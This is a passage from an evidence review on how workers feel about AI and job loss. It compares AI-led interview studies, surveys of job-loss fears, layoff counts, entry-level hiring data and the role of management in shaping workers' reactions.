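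Being interviewed can also change what people think. Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, randomly assigned 2,243 Americans to different combinations of standard questions and AI-led interviews about immigration and tariffs. *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (IDEA at The Ohio State University, 2025) reports that the AI drew out about 0.75 more reasons per person on immigration and 0.63 on tariffs. But people who first chose an answer and then explained it to the AI moved slightly further from the middle when they answered again later. Having to justify a view may have made them surer of it. The shift was tiny and would tend to reduce ambivalence. An interviewer who asks for hopes and then for fears might increase it, but Austin and colleagues did not test this.

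### What people will tell an AI

People may be franker with a machine than with a person, who might judge them. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a paper on AI voice interviewers, cites years of research in which people disclosed more about sensitive topics in automated surveys. It also cites a finding that more conversational chatbots led people to reveal more about themselves but made them slightly more likely to give answers that made them look good.

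In one of Anthropic's transcripts, a software developer told the interviewer that the developers shared their AI methods with one another but "completely hide it from management". The developer had finished one job in 16 minutes and taken the rest of the day off without telling the employer. Van Nuenen and colleagues point out that the AI interviewer had no power to punish anyone. Workers are unlikely to be this open in an interview arranged by their human resources department, so AI-led interviews have an advantage here over several of the studies that found progress or little change.

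Participants who admitted hiding their AI use from their boss may still have been reluctant to criticise AI, because they knew that an AI was interviewing them on the website of the company that makes it. Anthropic lists these demand characteristics as a limitation, and says that recruiting through crowdwork platforms may have favoured people who had experience with AI or viewed it positively. Participants also rated the interview highly, with 97.6% scoring their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7 and 99% saying they would recommend the format. They may have enjoyed it, but crowdworkers also have good reason to be agreeable to whoever is paying them.

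The later study has a stronger bias of the same kind, since everyone in it already used Claude. People who had tried AI and given it up in disgust could not take part. Such a sample probably exaggerates hope more than it does mixed feelings, but it will miss people whose accounts are wholly regressive.

Text also loses tone, which is why one of Shekhar and Saurombe's programs misread sarcastic Reddit comments. This makes ambivalence especially hard to detect, because a sigh or a laugh often shows which half of a mixed sentence the speaker means. Voice interviews solve only part of the problem if researchers store only the transcripts, as Wuttke and colleagues did.

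### Whether people describe their use of AI correctly

Anthropic could compare what interviewees said about their use of AI with how people in general use Claude, though nobody can check a worker's fears this way. Of the interviewees, 65% described AI's main role in their work as augmentation and 35% as automation. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude conversations, 47% of tasks involved augmentation and 49% automation. It looks as if people hand over more work to AI, and work with it less, than they say.

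The comparison between the interviews and the Claude conversations is limited because they involved different people, and the interviewees may have used other companies' tools. Some people may also have rewritten Claude's output after the chat ended, which would make their work more collaborative than it appears in the chat.

One of the percentages also counts people, while the other counts tasks. Suppose 100 workers each use AI for ten tasks. For 65 of them, six of the ten tasks are collaborative, and for the other 35, only two are. Then 65% of the workers mainly collaborate with AI, but only 46% of all the tasks are collaborative. This gap is about as large as the one Anthropic found, and it arises without anyone misremembering or exaggerating.

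The 18-point gap fits with other signs that people slant their self-reports, though it does not prove the reports wrong. In the first study, 69% of the general workers mentioned a stigma against using AI at work, which gives them a reason to describe it as an assistant. All 125 creatives wanted to stay in control of their work, but many admitted that AI sometimes made the creative decisions, and one artist put the split at 60% AI and 40% their own ideas. If people do overstate how much they are in charge, their accounts will be too hopeful about the present, but their fears about the future would be no less real.

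### Fifty creative workers and other independent evidence

Human interviewers have explored similar questions without a sponsor that sells AI. *AI is Taking Over the World* (2026), by Ravenelle and colleagues, sorts the 50 creative workers interviewed into three ideal types, or simplified portraits that real people fit more or less closely. The "Hardly Worried" thought they were uniquely protected from AI's bad effects. The "Heartbroken" feared they were about to lose careers they loved. The "Hired Guns" often knew the risks but saw training or introducing AI as a way to earn quick money or find new work.

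Only the Hired Guns clearly combine hope with an awareness of danger. The Hardly Worried tell something like a stability narrative and the Heartbroken a regressive one, so this study counts partly against the view that most workers hold hope and fear together. The sample seems to divide into camps, since Ravenelle and colleagues conclude that the workers' perceptions differ so much that anyone trying to organise these workers would first have to deal with the disagreement, along with differences in their finances.

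Some of the contrast with Anthropic's study comes from method. Researchers who sort people into types look for what separates them and give less weight to exceptions. A model that labels every hope and fear in a transcript will find mixtures, because most people express more than one. But the two studies agree about livelihoods. Anthropic's interviewees were also least likely to combine hope and fear on that subject.

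Other independent studies treat hope and fear as compatible. *Content creators' hopes and fears about artificial intelligence* describes two surveys of content creators, the first of 100 people and the second of 307. In the first, participants thought AI might relieve an unmanageable workload but might also make them redundant in some contexts. The summary describes the group as a whole, so it does not show how many individuals held both views.

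In *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026) surveyed 403 professional writers. They measured how much each writer saw AI as a rival and how much as a collaborator, and examined the two in combination. This works better than a single scale from negative to positive, which would place a writer who scores high on both measures in the middle, alongside one who has no strong feelings about AI.

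## What fear of job loss follows: use of AI, exposed tasks or actual layoffs

A worker may fear for her job because her employer is laying people off, because AI could do most of her tasks, or because she has used AI and seen it do those tasks. The same poll result would mean something different in each case. If fear follows layoffs, a rise in reported fear probably reflects more layoffs. If it follows use, some workers feel safe only because they haven't tried the tools yet, and the calm that several interview studies found may not last.

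### An average of one in five

*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 25,146 American workers, conducted in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. About 7,500 of them used generative AI at work. Respondents estimated the chance that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average estimate was 20%, with 25% among people who used AI at work and 18% among those who did not.

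On average, workers put the chance at one in five, but 53% of non-users and 40% of users put it below 5%. Since a little over a third of workers use AI, just under half of all workers answered below 5%, and the median answer was probably not much above 5%. A minority with high answers pulls the average up. For example, if the non-users who answered below 5% said 2% on average, the other 47% must have averaged about 36% to bring the figure for all non-users to 18%.

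Some of the high answers may not be real forecasts. Survey researchers have long noticed that people who have no idea often say 50%, and that people tend to rate a cause as likelier when a question names it. In a 2024 New York Fed survey, workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason at 13% within a year, or about 24% over two years. If the answers about AI were taken at face value, AI alone would account for most of that risk.

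The figures for users and non-users may also cover different periods. The first wave did not include the question, the next four included it only for people who used AI at work, and the March 2026 wave included it for everyone. Hartley and colleagues do not say whether the users' 25% comes from March 2026 alone or from all five waves that included the question. Other surveys found that fear was rising over this period, so if the users' figure includes older answers, the gap in March 2026 may have been wider than seven points.

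### More hours, more fear

Among workers who use AI, those who use it for more hours are more afraid of losing their jobs. Hartley and colleagues compare workers in the same broad occupational group, adjusting for age, gender, race and education. They find that using AI for ten more hours a week is associated with a 3.2 percentage point increase in the chance workers give of losing their job. The link is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but it is not large. The median user spends five hours a week with AI and puts the chance at 25%, while someone who spends fifteen hours would, on average, put it at 28%.

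Workers in occupations more exposed to AI also fear job loss more, whether or not they use AI themselves. In occupations where language models could speed up more of the tasks, workers put their chance of losing their job at 21% on average, compared with 16% in less exposed occupations.

Fear of job loss also varies with what people use AI for. The researchers split users at the median level of fear and compared how many in each half used AI for each of 35 kinds of task.

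| Task | Users with more fear | Users with less fear |
|---|---|---|
| Technology design | 18.9% | 12.9% |
| Programming | 16.9% | 12.8% |
| Mathematics | 14.3% | 10.1% |
| Speaking | 13.4% | 8.7% |
| Equipment maintenance | 9.6% | 5.2% |
| Learning strategies | 17.3% | 21.3% |
| Writing | 33.9% | 48.5% |

Hartley and colleagues interpret this as learning by doing. A programmer who asks AI for code watches it do the core of her job, while someone who asks it to draft an email finds that it speeds up her work. On this account, the programmer's fear draws on what she has seen AI do, even if nobody at her firm has lost a job.

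The explanation is plausible, but the survey had no question about which tasks were core to a worker's job. Writing is central to some jobs. Secretaries are among the workers who most often use AI for writing, and those who used AI put their risk at 28% on average. Lawyers also often write with AI but put theirs at 11%. These figures are rough, because the survey included only 26 secretaries and 69 lawyers. The explanation fits equipment maintenance poorly, because a chatbot can advise on a repair but cannot carry it out. The table also compares raw shares, so part of the gap in writing could arise because lawyers and university teachers write a lot and have secure jobs for other reasons.

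### Did exposed occupations lose jobs?

To find out whether the fear matched events, Hartley and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time between groups. Their turning point was the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In simplified form, the model for each occupation and month is:

outcome = occupation's usual level + month's general level + β × exposure × after

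The variable "after" is 1 from December 2022 and 0 before. Suppose job advertisements fell by 12% for payroll clerks after ChatGPT's release and by 8% for roofers, whose tasks AI can barely affect. Under this design, the 8% fall common to both counts as the effect of the economy, and the other four percentage points count as the possible effect of AI. This is valid only if advertisements for both occupations would have changed by the same percentage without ChatGPT.

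The researchers used each occupation's exposure to AI to predict adoption, the share of its workers who would use AI if use depended on exposure alone. They didn't use actual adoption because struggling firms may push staff to use AI, which would make AI look harmful even if it had no effect. The table shows what was associated with ten percentage points more predicted adoption.

| Outcome | Estimate | Largest harm the data allow |
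|---|---|---|
| Job postings, to February 2025 | 2.7% fewer | About 8% fewer |
| Monthly moves from work into unemployment, to November 2025 | 0.14 points more, on a base of about 1.1% | About 0.37 points more |

Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. Moves out of the labour force altogether showed no significant change either.

The one exception came when the researchers replaced their theoretical exposure score with one that Anthropic built largely from observed use of Claude. Postings then fell by 11% for every ten points of exposure, a significant result. The researchers discount it because use may be heaviest where firms were already cutting costs. That is a fair concern, but their conclusion still says the findings hold with an alternative exposure measure, and the one on postings does not.

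The test is also less sensitive than "no significant effect" suggests. It can detect only differences between occupations. If workers' fears had come true exactly, 21% of the more exposed half and 16% of the less exposed half would have lost their jobs over two years, and the monthly rate of job loss would have been about a quarter of a percentage point higher in the more exposed half. When Hartley and colleagues compared the most exposed quarter of occupations with the least exposed quarter, their estimate was consistent with a difference of up to about 0.6 points, so the test could have missed job losses that matched the difference in fear.

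Job losses as large as the average answer would have been visible without any such comparison. A 20% loss over two years is about 0.9% of jobs a month. Even allowing for people who go straight into another job, that would have nearly doubled the usual flow into unemployment, and no increase close to that size occurred.

### Job cuts and entry-level hiring in 2026

More recent figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find work and counts the job cuts employers announce. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 75,321 cuts for November 2026, 71% more than in October. Employers announced 692,510 cuts in the first eleven months of the year, 41% fewer than in the same period a year earlier.

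AI's share of that smaller total has grown. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports that employers blamed AI for 21% of the year's cuts. That was 142,393 cuts, 160% more than in the same period of 2025. In November they blamed AI for 20,992, more than 16 times as many as in October. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) adds that insurers and consumer goods makers were now citing AI, as well as technology companies.

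These counts are a rough guide to what AI has done. A jump of that size within a month probably comes from a few large employers. An announced cut may also be years away. Blumenfeld mentions, for example, that Procter & Gamble plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. People outside a company also can't easily check its reasons for cutting jobs. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon, while investing heavily in AI, attributed 16,000 job cuts to reducing bureaucracy. It also reports that the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, found anxiety about AI's effect on the labour market to be widespread but largely speculative.

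Even if employers' announcements are taken at face value, workers' fear of losing their jobs far exceeds the AI-related cuts announced. At this year's pace, employers in the United States would announce about 310,000 such cuts in two years, or 0.2% of the country's roughly 160 million jobs. The average chance of job loss that workers state, 20%, is 100 times that share, and a typical worker's answer of around 5% is about 25 times as high. Announcements leave out small firms and contracts that aren't renewed, but they would have to miss nearly all AI-related job losses to explain the difference.

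The overall job market gives no clear signal either. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that the number of jobs fell slightly, although forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, and that unemployment also fell, to 4%.

People starting their careers have fared worse. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026 and finds no widespread displacement. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had grown by about 4% since November 2022, compared with 6% overall. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the rest. The exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others, up from a 15% shortfall in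 July 2025.

Employers produced this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more. Workers left or lost their jobs less often than before, and among the young this decline was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in barely exposed ones. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Where they mostly use it to augment their work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Anthropic's researchers found a similar pattern in a government household survey. Unemployment did not rise systematically among the most exposed workers, but the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations fell by 14%, a drop that was only just statistically significant.

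AI may not be the reason young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind. Brookings describes research in which postings in these occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, which fits rising interest rates better than AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that adjusting for occupations' sensitivity to those rates barely changes it. Education is harder for them to rule out. Young workers in the most exposed occupations fell behind those in the least exposed by 18 percentage points, but by only 9 after an adjustment for the share of people in each occupation with degrees. With all adjustments together, the gap is 8 points, which could be due to chance. Graduates may be struggling for some other reason, or AI may affect them most because it is good at what they learned at university. The researchers leave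 both possibilities open and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

### Mistaken or early

Hartley and colleagues contrast workers' fears with outcomes in their title and abstract, and they write in the abstract that the fears "are not borne out". But none of the forecast periods had ended. The first workers to answer the question did so in early 2025 and were looking ahead to early 2027, and those who answered in March 2026 were looking ahead to 2028. Data on job losses up to November 2025 therefore cannot refute their forecasts. The researchers accept in their conclusion that they can't tell whether workers are correctly foreseeing displacement or misreading their own experience.

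There is some reason to take workers' fears seriously, because they did not overestimate their overall risk of job loss in 2024. They expected a 13% chance of losing their job within a year, and the rate of job loss in another survey was 16%. Employers in more industries have also begun to cite AI as a reason for layoffs, and AI has improved a great deal since the job-postings data end. But workers have no record of forecasting job losses to AI, which most of them have never seen.

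Workers' average forecast of job loss is probably too high but not arbitrary. For losses to reach 20%, or even 5%, in the time left, they would have to depart from everything in the payroll data so far. Workers seem to have a rough sense of which jobs are at risk, since those in exposed occupations give higher odds of losing their jobs.

The survey question, though, was about people with jobs losing them, while the clearest change is that young people have more trouble getting hired. That could still frighten people who have jobs. If employers in her field have stopped hiring, a 24-year-old analyst has more to lose from being dismissed, even if dismissal is no more likely than before.

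### Exposure and speed in 80,508 interviews

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a further analysis of the company's interviews with Claude users, also examines exposure. Nobody had asked the users to rate their risk, so Claude searched each transcript for signs that AI was already replacing or substantially reducing the person's own role, or would probably do so soon. A second measure, observed exposure, was the share of an occupation's tasks for which people are seen using Claude.

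For every ten points of observed exposure, the share of people who described AI as a threat to their job rose by 1.3 points. That is a difference of about ten points between a cook, whose job has no measured exposure, and a computer programmer, whose job has 75%. People in the most exposed quarter mentioned this worry three times as often as those in the least exposed. One software engineer was concerned "pretty much 24/7".

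Early-career workers were much more likely than senior ones to express concern. This fits the payroll data on hiring, as well as workers' answers about who benefits when AI makes them more productive. Among those who named a beneficiary, 60% of early-career workers named themselves, compared with 80% of senior professionals.

The perceived threat to jobs had a U-shaped relationship with how AI had changed people's working speed. People whom AI had slowed down were more likely to see a threat, including artists and writers who found it too rigid for their own work but expected it to flood their market. Among everyone else, the perceived threat rose steadily as the speed-up grew. Someone whose two-hour task now takes fifteen minutes may well wonder what her employer will do with the time saved.

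These results support the idea that fear follows what AI can do, but they rest on Claude's inferences. Claude could infer a career stage for only about half the people. It also inferred both occupation and perceived job threat from the same conversation. If it is more likely to interpret an ambiguous remark as fear of job loss when the speaker is a programmer than when the speaker is a teacher, the link between fear and exposure would look stronger than it is. Anthropic recommends checking the findings with surveys that ask people directly.

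One such survey, *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Bracha, Hagler and Tang, 2026), found almost the opposite pattern in a nationally representative sample of American household heads. Concern about losing one's job to AI was highest, at 21%, among those who neither agreed nor disagreed that AI had made them more productive. It was about 6% at both ends of the agreement scale.

The two studies had different kinds of workers at the low end of productivity gains. In the interviews, they were Claude users whom AI had slowed down. In the household survey, they were mostly workers who had handed no tasks to AI, probably because it did not suit their jobs, and they had little reason to feel threatened. The studies do conflict at the high end, because the workers with the biggest gains were the most fearful users in one and among the calmest in the other. Only 6% of the household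 sample, at most about 80 people per wave, strongly agreed that they were more productive. The interviews are therefore stronger evidence on numbers alone, but Bracha and colleagues asked everyone the question.

Workers who gave a neutral answer may have been uncomfortable because they had taken on AI, and perhaps a higher workload, without getting much faster. Of these workers, 19% reported new and unmanageable expectations at work since AI arrived, compared with 9% of those with the largest gains.

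### Surveys in which users are calmer

Two other Anthropic surveys seem to contradict the claim that using AI raises fear of job loss. For the Economic Index Survey, which began in April 2026, Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their sessions and measured how often each person delegated, that is, gave Claude a whole task with little further input.

People who delegated the most to AI were the most optimistic about its effect on their work over the next year. This held for all six aspects in the survey: pay, job security, the ability to find a new job, meaning, autonomy and contact with other people. The links were strongest for pay and finding a new job. People who delegated more were also more likely to say that AI had made their skills more valuable.

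For Anthropic's Public Record survey (2026), YouGov polled 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. When shown a list of 20 possible harms from AI, 64% said they were at least somewhat worried about job loss. The share was 54% among people who used AI at work every day and 70% among people who did not use AI at all.

| Survey | Measure of use | Question about jobs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
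| Hartley and colleagues | Any use at work, and hours a week | Chance of losing own job to AI within two years | Users and heavier users more fearful |
| Anthropic, Economic Index Survey | Share of sessions delegated | AI's effect on own work over the next year | Heavier delegators more optimistic |
| Anthropic, Public Record | Daily use at work, or none | Worry about job loss as a harm from AI | Daily users less worried |

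Gallup's surveys are on the side of Hartley's team, with more than twice as much fear among frequent users.

### Why the findings differ

Part of the conflict arises because the questions are about different people's jobs. The Public Record item lists job loss among AI's harms, alongside misinformation and surveillance, and a retired person or a student can be worried about it. Hartley and colleagues asked workers about their own jobs. As in the polls on jobs in general, answers to the two kinds of question can differ widely. Bracha and colleagues found that 10% of workers were concerned about losing their own job to AI in December 2025, twice as many as a year earlier, while 60% expected AI to bring layoffs or fewer workers in their industry. In trade, manufacturing and transport the figures were 3% and 65%. A warehouse worker who never uses AI may feel safe himself but expect it to ruin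 other people's careers. He would appear worried in the Public Record and unworried in the Hartley survey.

The Public Record gap may also have little to do with jobs. Daily users were 16 points less worried than non-users both about job loss and about becoming unable to think without AI. If using AI had reassured them about employment, it is not obvious why it would reassure them equally about dependence, to which they are more exposed than non-users. Greater optimism about technology in general would explain both. The 6% who used AI daily both at work and at home were less worried about every harm on the list, and nearly two-thirds of them called themselves early adopters, against 30% of the public. Anthropic acknowledges this. Education cannot explain the gap, because more educated people use AI more at work but were more worried about job loss.

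The Economic Index Survey is harder to reconcile, since it asked people about their own work. But its sample is unusual. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and 23% in management, only 12% were women, and Anthropic left out anyone with fewer than five sessions. A business owner who lets Claude build her company's website has no employer who could replace her, while an employee who does the same may be showing her manager that the company needs fewer people. If owners and managers delegate more, their position could partly explain the link between delegation and optimism.

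The two surveys also measure different things. An accountant who spends fifteen hours a week going through spreadsheets with an AI, correcting it at each step, would count as a heavy user in the Hartley survey. One who delegates a whole report to it in ten minutes would count as a heavy delegator in Anthropic's. Both results could be true if long hours with AI come with pressure to produce more while delegation frees up time. But this explanation is hard to reconcile with the learning-by-doing account, which implies that delegators should be the most frightened, since they see AI finish whole tasks alone.

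People who delegated more to AI also said it could do a larger share of their tasks without help, but they did not conclude that this was bad for them. In Lazarus and Folkman's terms, they may see the same threat as the worried programmer but judge that they can cope, because they expect AI to make it easier to find another job. Hartley's question about the chance of losing a job measures the threat, while Anthropic's questions about pay and prospects also measure coping. The same person could therefore give a worrying answer to Hartley and a cheerful one to Anthropic.

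AI users in Anthropic's sample and in the Hartley survey may not differ much in how likely they think they are to lose their jobs to AI, given that the surveys asked about different periods. In Anthropic's sample, 10% thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their job within a year for any reason, and 38% of those, or about 4% of the whole sample, gave AI as the reason. In the Hartley survey, 10% of users put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years above 50%. Anthropic's respondents were more worried about junior colleagues, and more than a third thought a junior colleague had a better than 60% chance of losing their job within the year.

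Cause and effect could also be reversed in every one of these studies. Someone who fears for her job may spend extra hours using AI to keep up, just as the payroll clerk in the earlier example retrained because she was worried. Hours and fear would then be linked even if using AI taught her nothing. Enthusiasts may likewise delegate more because they already trust AI. Anthropic tried to check this by adjusting for how long people had used Claude, and the results barely changed. But early adopters are not always enthusiasts, and the company says it cannot rule this explanation out.

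Of these explanations, the difference between one's own job and society best accounts for the Public Record result, followed by early adopters' general optimism. The unusual sample and reverse causation seem the most likely explanations for the Economic Index Survey result, though no one has tested either properly. The Hartley survey is the most direct evidence of the three on whether American workers who use AI more see a greater risk to their own jobs. They do, by a few percentage points, but this does not show that using AI caused the fear.

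### Data that would decide

Some of the checks can use existing data. Anthropic records both how long and how people use Claude, so its researchers could compare hours and delegation in the same people, separately for employees and business owners. The March 2026 questionnaire in the Hartley study also asked people how likely it was that at least one coworker would lose a job to AI. If users give higher chances than non-users for themselves but not for their coworkers, the distinction between one's own job and other people's matters as much as it seems to.

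Finding out whether use causes fear would take an experiment. An employer introducing an AI tool in stages could choose at random which teams get it first, and researchers could ask everyone the same question about their own job before the tool arrives and again six months later. They could then compare each worker's two answers, and the teams still waiting would show how much fear had risen anyway. If fear rose more in the teams with the tool, that would be good support for learning by doing. If it rose equally in both groups, the link in the surveys would have more to do with who chooses to use AI. The researchers would also need to record workload and what managers said about job cuts, because either could frighten people more than the tool itself.

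Researchers can find out whether the fear is accurate only by following up with workers later. The earliest two-year forecasts end in early 2027. If researchers could then trace the people who made them, they could see whether workers who had said 50% lost their jobs more often than those who had said 2%, and how many of those losses were related to AI.

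## How employers and managers change workers' reactions

Two people can use the same AI tool for the same work and differ widely in how much they fear for their jobs. Some researchers think employers explain much of this difference, because they choose which tasks to give to AI and how to treat the people who did them. The strong version of this claim is that the way an employer introduces AI affects whether workers feel threatened more than the technology does. Surveys give fair support to the weaker claim that it has some effect, but very little of the evidence comes from experiments.

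### What a worker loses with a task

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, Selenko, Bankins and colleagues (2022) start from identity, a worker's understanding of who she is through her work. They imagine a bank loan consultant who is proud of deciding on loans worth millions of euros, until management gives those decisions to an algorithm that nobody can interpret. They also describe a surgeon who uses AI to analyse video during operations, which shortens surgery and improves patients' outcomes. AI changes the core of both jobs, but it helps the surgeon do hers better and takes away the task the consultant was proud of.

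In this framework, AI can complement a worker's tasks, replace them or create new ones, and one tool may do all three at once. The translator from the earlier examples might ask her tool for a legal term, stop writing first drafts because the tool produces them, and spend her afternoons checking its text. Help with terminology can make her better at something she already values, though she may have to unlearn old habits. Losing the first draft gives her fewer chances to be the writer she sees herself as. But workers may welcome losing a task that kept them from the work they wanted to do, as paperwork did for the Austrian counsellors. New tasks can grow into a new role, but some people mourn the old work and avoid the new.

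Selenko and colleagues cite interview studies in which workers first saw imposed changes as a threat and gradually came to accept them. Acceptance depended on whether workers had a say, whether the change came slowly and whether they could learn in a safe setting. The researchers advise employers to begin changes with tasks that matter little to workers' identity.

A threat to a worker's identity is different from the fear of losing a job. Selenko and colleagues cite evidence that senior experts feel more threatened than beginners when AI takes over tasks, whereas in Anthropic's interviews early-career workers worried more about their jobs. The senior loan consultant may keep his job and salary and still feel that he has lost his profession, so a promise of job security would not help him much.

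The framework is a set of proposals, and its creators say researchers still need to compare different ways of introducing AI. AI can also do far more than it could in 2022, so a tool that helps with someone's tasks one year may replace the person in those tasks the next.

### Fear among frequent users in the Gallup panel

Makridis (2026), in *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears*, tested the claim about managers on a large scale, using four waves of the Gallup Workforce Panel from 2023 to early 2026. The panel repeatedly surveys many of the same American employees. The outcome was workers' answer to Gallup's question about losing their job to technology or AI within five years. Makridis counted workers as "frequent" users if they used AI daily or a few times a week. Workers also rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed with statements such as "I am treated with respect at work" and "My organization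 cares about my overall wellbeing".

In most waves, frequent users were more than twice as likely as less frequent users to think job loss "very likely", which agrees with what Hartley and colleagues found for hours of use. But *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, from the American policy research group EIG, found that non-users were 18 points more likely than users to worry about AI's effect on their own careers. Gallup's article compares frequent users with people who use AI a few times a month or year, and people who have never tried AI may fear it for other reasons. *What is Work For?* (2026) found that active users saw more risk of automation to their own jobs in Denmark and especially India, two of the four countries it covers. If the link between use and fear varies by country, it probably depends on more than the technology.

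Makridis first compared different workers with one another. Those whose workplaces were one standard deviation better on his measures had 13% to 24% lower odds of greater fear of job loss. If 19% of workers in an average workplace thought job loss was somewhat or very likely, about 15% to 17% would think so in the better workplace.

He also compared the same worker at different times. These within-person estimates remove lasting differences between people, such as a pessimistic temperament. In simplified form, such a model looks like this:

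fear = worker's usual level + wave's general level + a × frequent use + b × cared for + c × (frequent use × cared for)

Here "cared for" is 1 for workers who give their employer the highest rating and 0 for everyone else. The number *a* is the extra fear associated with frequent use among workers who give a lower rating. Among those who give the highest rating, the extra fear is *a* + *c*, which is smaller because *c* is negative.

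| Comparison | Difference in fear |
|---|---|
| Frequent against less frequent users, "very likely" only, in 2024, when the gap was widest | 6.7 points more |
| Frequent use, "somewhat" or "very likely", across the main models | About 3 to 12.9 points more |
| Highest rating for care about wellbeing, comparing different workers | 6 to 6.8 points less |
| Extra fear of frequent users who give the highest rating for respect | 6.8 points smaller |
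| Extra fear of frequent users who give the highest rating for care about wellbeing | Up to 9.0 points smaller (working paper) or 11.1 (Gallup's article) |

Suppose 15% of infrequent users fear for their jobs, whether or not they feel cared for by their employer. If frequent use adds 12.9 points, the highest estimate, among workers who do not feel cared for, about 28% of those frequent users would fear for their jobs. Among frequent users who do feel cared for, the share would be about 19% if feeling cared for reduces the increase by 9.0 points, and about 17% if it reduces it by 11.1 points.

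The working paper's abstract gives 9.0 points as the maximum, so the 11.1 must come from a different model, a different sample or a later round of analysis. Gallup's article says its figures hold when tracking the same worker over time, which suggests a within-person model, but neither the abstract nor the article identifies the model behind its figure, so the reason for the difference is uncertain. Using one figure rather than the other makes little difference to the example above.

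Better management could lower the national share of workers who fear for their jobs by less than two points, even if it moved every frequent user from a lower rating for respect to the highest. Makridis describes a 6.8-point swing as a large share of the 19% of workers who feared for their jobs in early 2026, but the swing applies only to frequent users, who were about 27% of employees by then.

The results are also not fully consistent. According to Gallup's article, good or bad management made little difference to infrequent users. If it made no difference to them and a difference of 11.1 points to frequent users, the average across all workers would be about three points. In the comparison between different workers, the gap was six to seven points. Part of that larger gap may come from people who are optimistic about both their employer and their prospects.

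### What the panel did not ask about managers

The statements about respect and wellbeing do not mention AI or what a manager has said about it. Gallup nevertheless tells managers in its article that explaining the purpose of AI will "directly reduce" fear. That advice may be good, but these statements do not test it.

Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, comes closer with a question from the same panel about whether the organisation had communicated a clear plan for integrating AI. Workers who said yes were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI frequently. However, the paper's main models cover engagement, burnout and job satisfaction, not fear. Since frequent users are more fearful, a clear plan could increase fear by turning more people into frequent users, unless it also reassures them.

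Whether a worker reports a clear plan also depends partly on the worker. Graduates were about ten percentage points more likely to report one than other employees. People who had recently received meaningful feedback were also more likely to report one, though by a smaller margin. Makridis suggests that employees infer their employer's strategy more from everyday conversations with managers than from formal announcements. If he is right, an email from the chief executive would achieve little where managers rarely talk to their staff.

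### Job design and four kinds of threat

Employers can also change the jobs themselves. In *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption*, Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,257 employees of one organisation about features of their jobs, such as autonomy and the variety of skills required, and about four threats from AI. The table gives average scores on a five-point scale, where higher means more threat.

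| Perceived threat | Analysts | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| More tasks and responsibilities because of AI | 3.19 | 3.29 |
| Less control over one's work | 2.37 | 2.10 |
| Loss of skills and expertise | 2.76 | 2.47 |
| Loss of status and position | 2.31 | 1.84 |

Directors expected fewer losses than analysts but slightly more extra work. None of the four scores measures fear of displacement. The last two are close to qualitative insecurity, and the first is not obviously a threat, since an ambitious analyst might welcome new responsibilities.

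Employees with more varied jobs and more autonomy were more likely to use AI. The odds were 37% higher for each unit on the variety scale and 22% higher for each unit on the autonomy scale. Fear of losing skills did not predict whether people used AI once the researchers accounted for job design. People who said AI had added to their tasks had, on average, used it for longer. AI may have brought them extra work, or they may have turned to it because they already had too much.

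Reich and colleagues conclude that getting people to use AI is "not simply a messaging or training problem", and advise employers to say which tasks they will not add just because AI is available. That advice is sensible, but the study is limited evidence about fear. It tested whether job design and threat predict AI use, not whether better jobs make people feel less threatened. Its models explained only about 3% to 4% of the variation in how often and how long people used AI. It also surveyed people only once, so it can't show what came first.

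### Training and consultation

Few workers seem to get the introduction to AI that Selenko and colleagues recommend. In interviews by De Leon and colleagues, workers in all four sectors were largely self-taught, and employers typically brought in AI without consulting them. Hospital staff said new tools came with an email at most, which hardly anyone read. In a survey of 8,500 workers worldwide, reported by the trade publication HR Dive, fewer than 25% had heard from their chief executive about AI's impact on the business, and 13% had heard from human resources. Managers and executives were the most concerned about technology changing their roles, which may make it harder for them to reassure their teams.

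The hospital interviews don't fit the strong version of the claim well. These workers had almost no say over the tools, yet few feared for their jobs, because they thought hands-on care needed a person. They worried about patients instead. One nurse feared that software would assign patients to staff without accounting for a nurse's pregnancy or severe anxiety. A unit clerk thought administrative jobs were easier to automate than the jobs of nurses, who move around the ward. The content of the job seems to explain these differences better than the way the hospital introduced AI.

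De Leon and colleagues argue that AI can do more of the tasks of administrative and entry-level workers, who are also less likely to get training or a say in how employers use it. They cite UC Berkeley Labor Center research that found AI more often brings heavier work, monitoring or partial automation to entry-level jobs than job loss, so polls about layoffs would miss most of these effects.

Consultation can address worries that have little to do with layoffs. When the American newspaper publisher McClatchy used AI to produce articles under reporters' bylines without their knowledge, the reporters objected mainly to the lack of consent and the risk to their credibility. In interviews, two journalists who build AI tools at other news organisations said they designed the tools with colleagues and gave everyone mandatory training. The interviews do not show whether those colleagues became less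 afraid.

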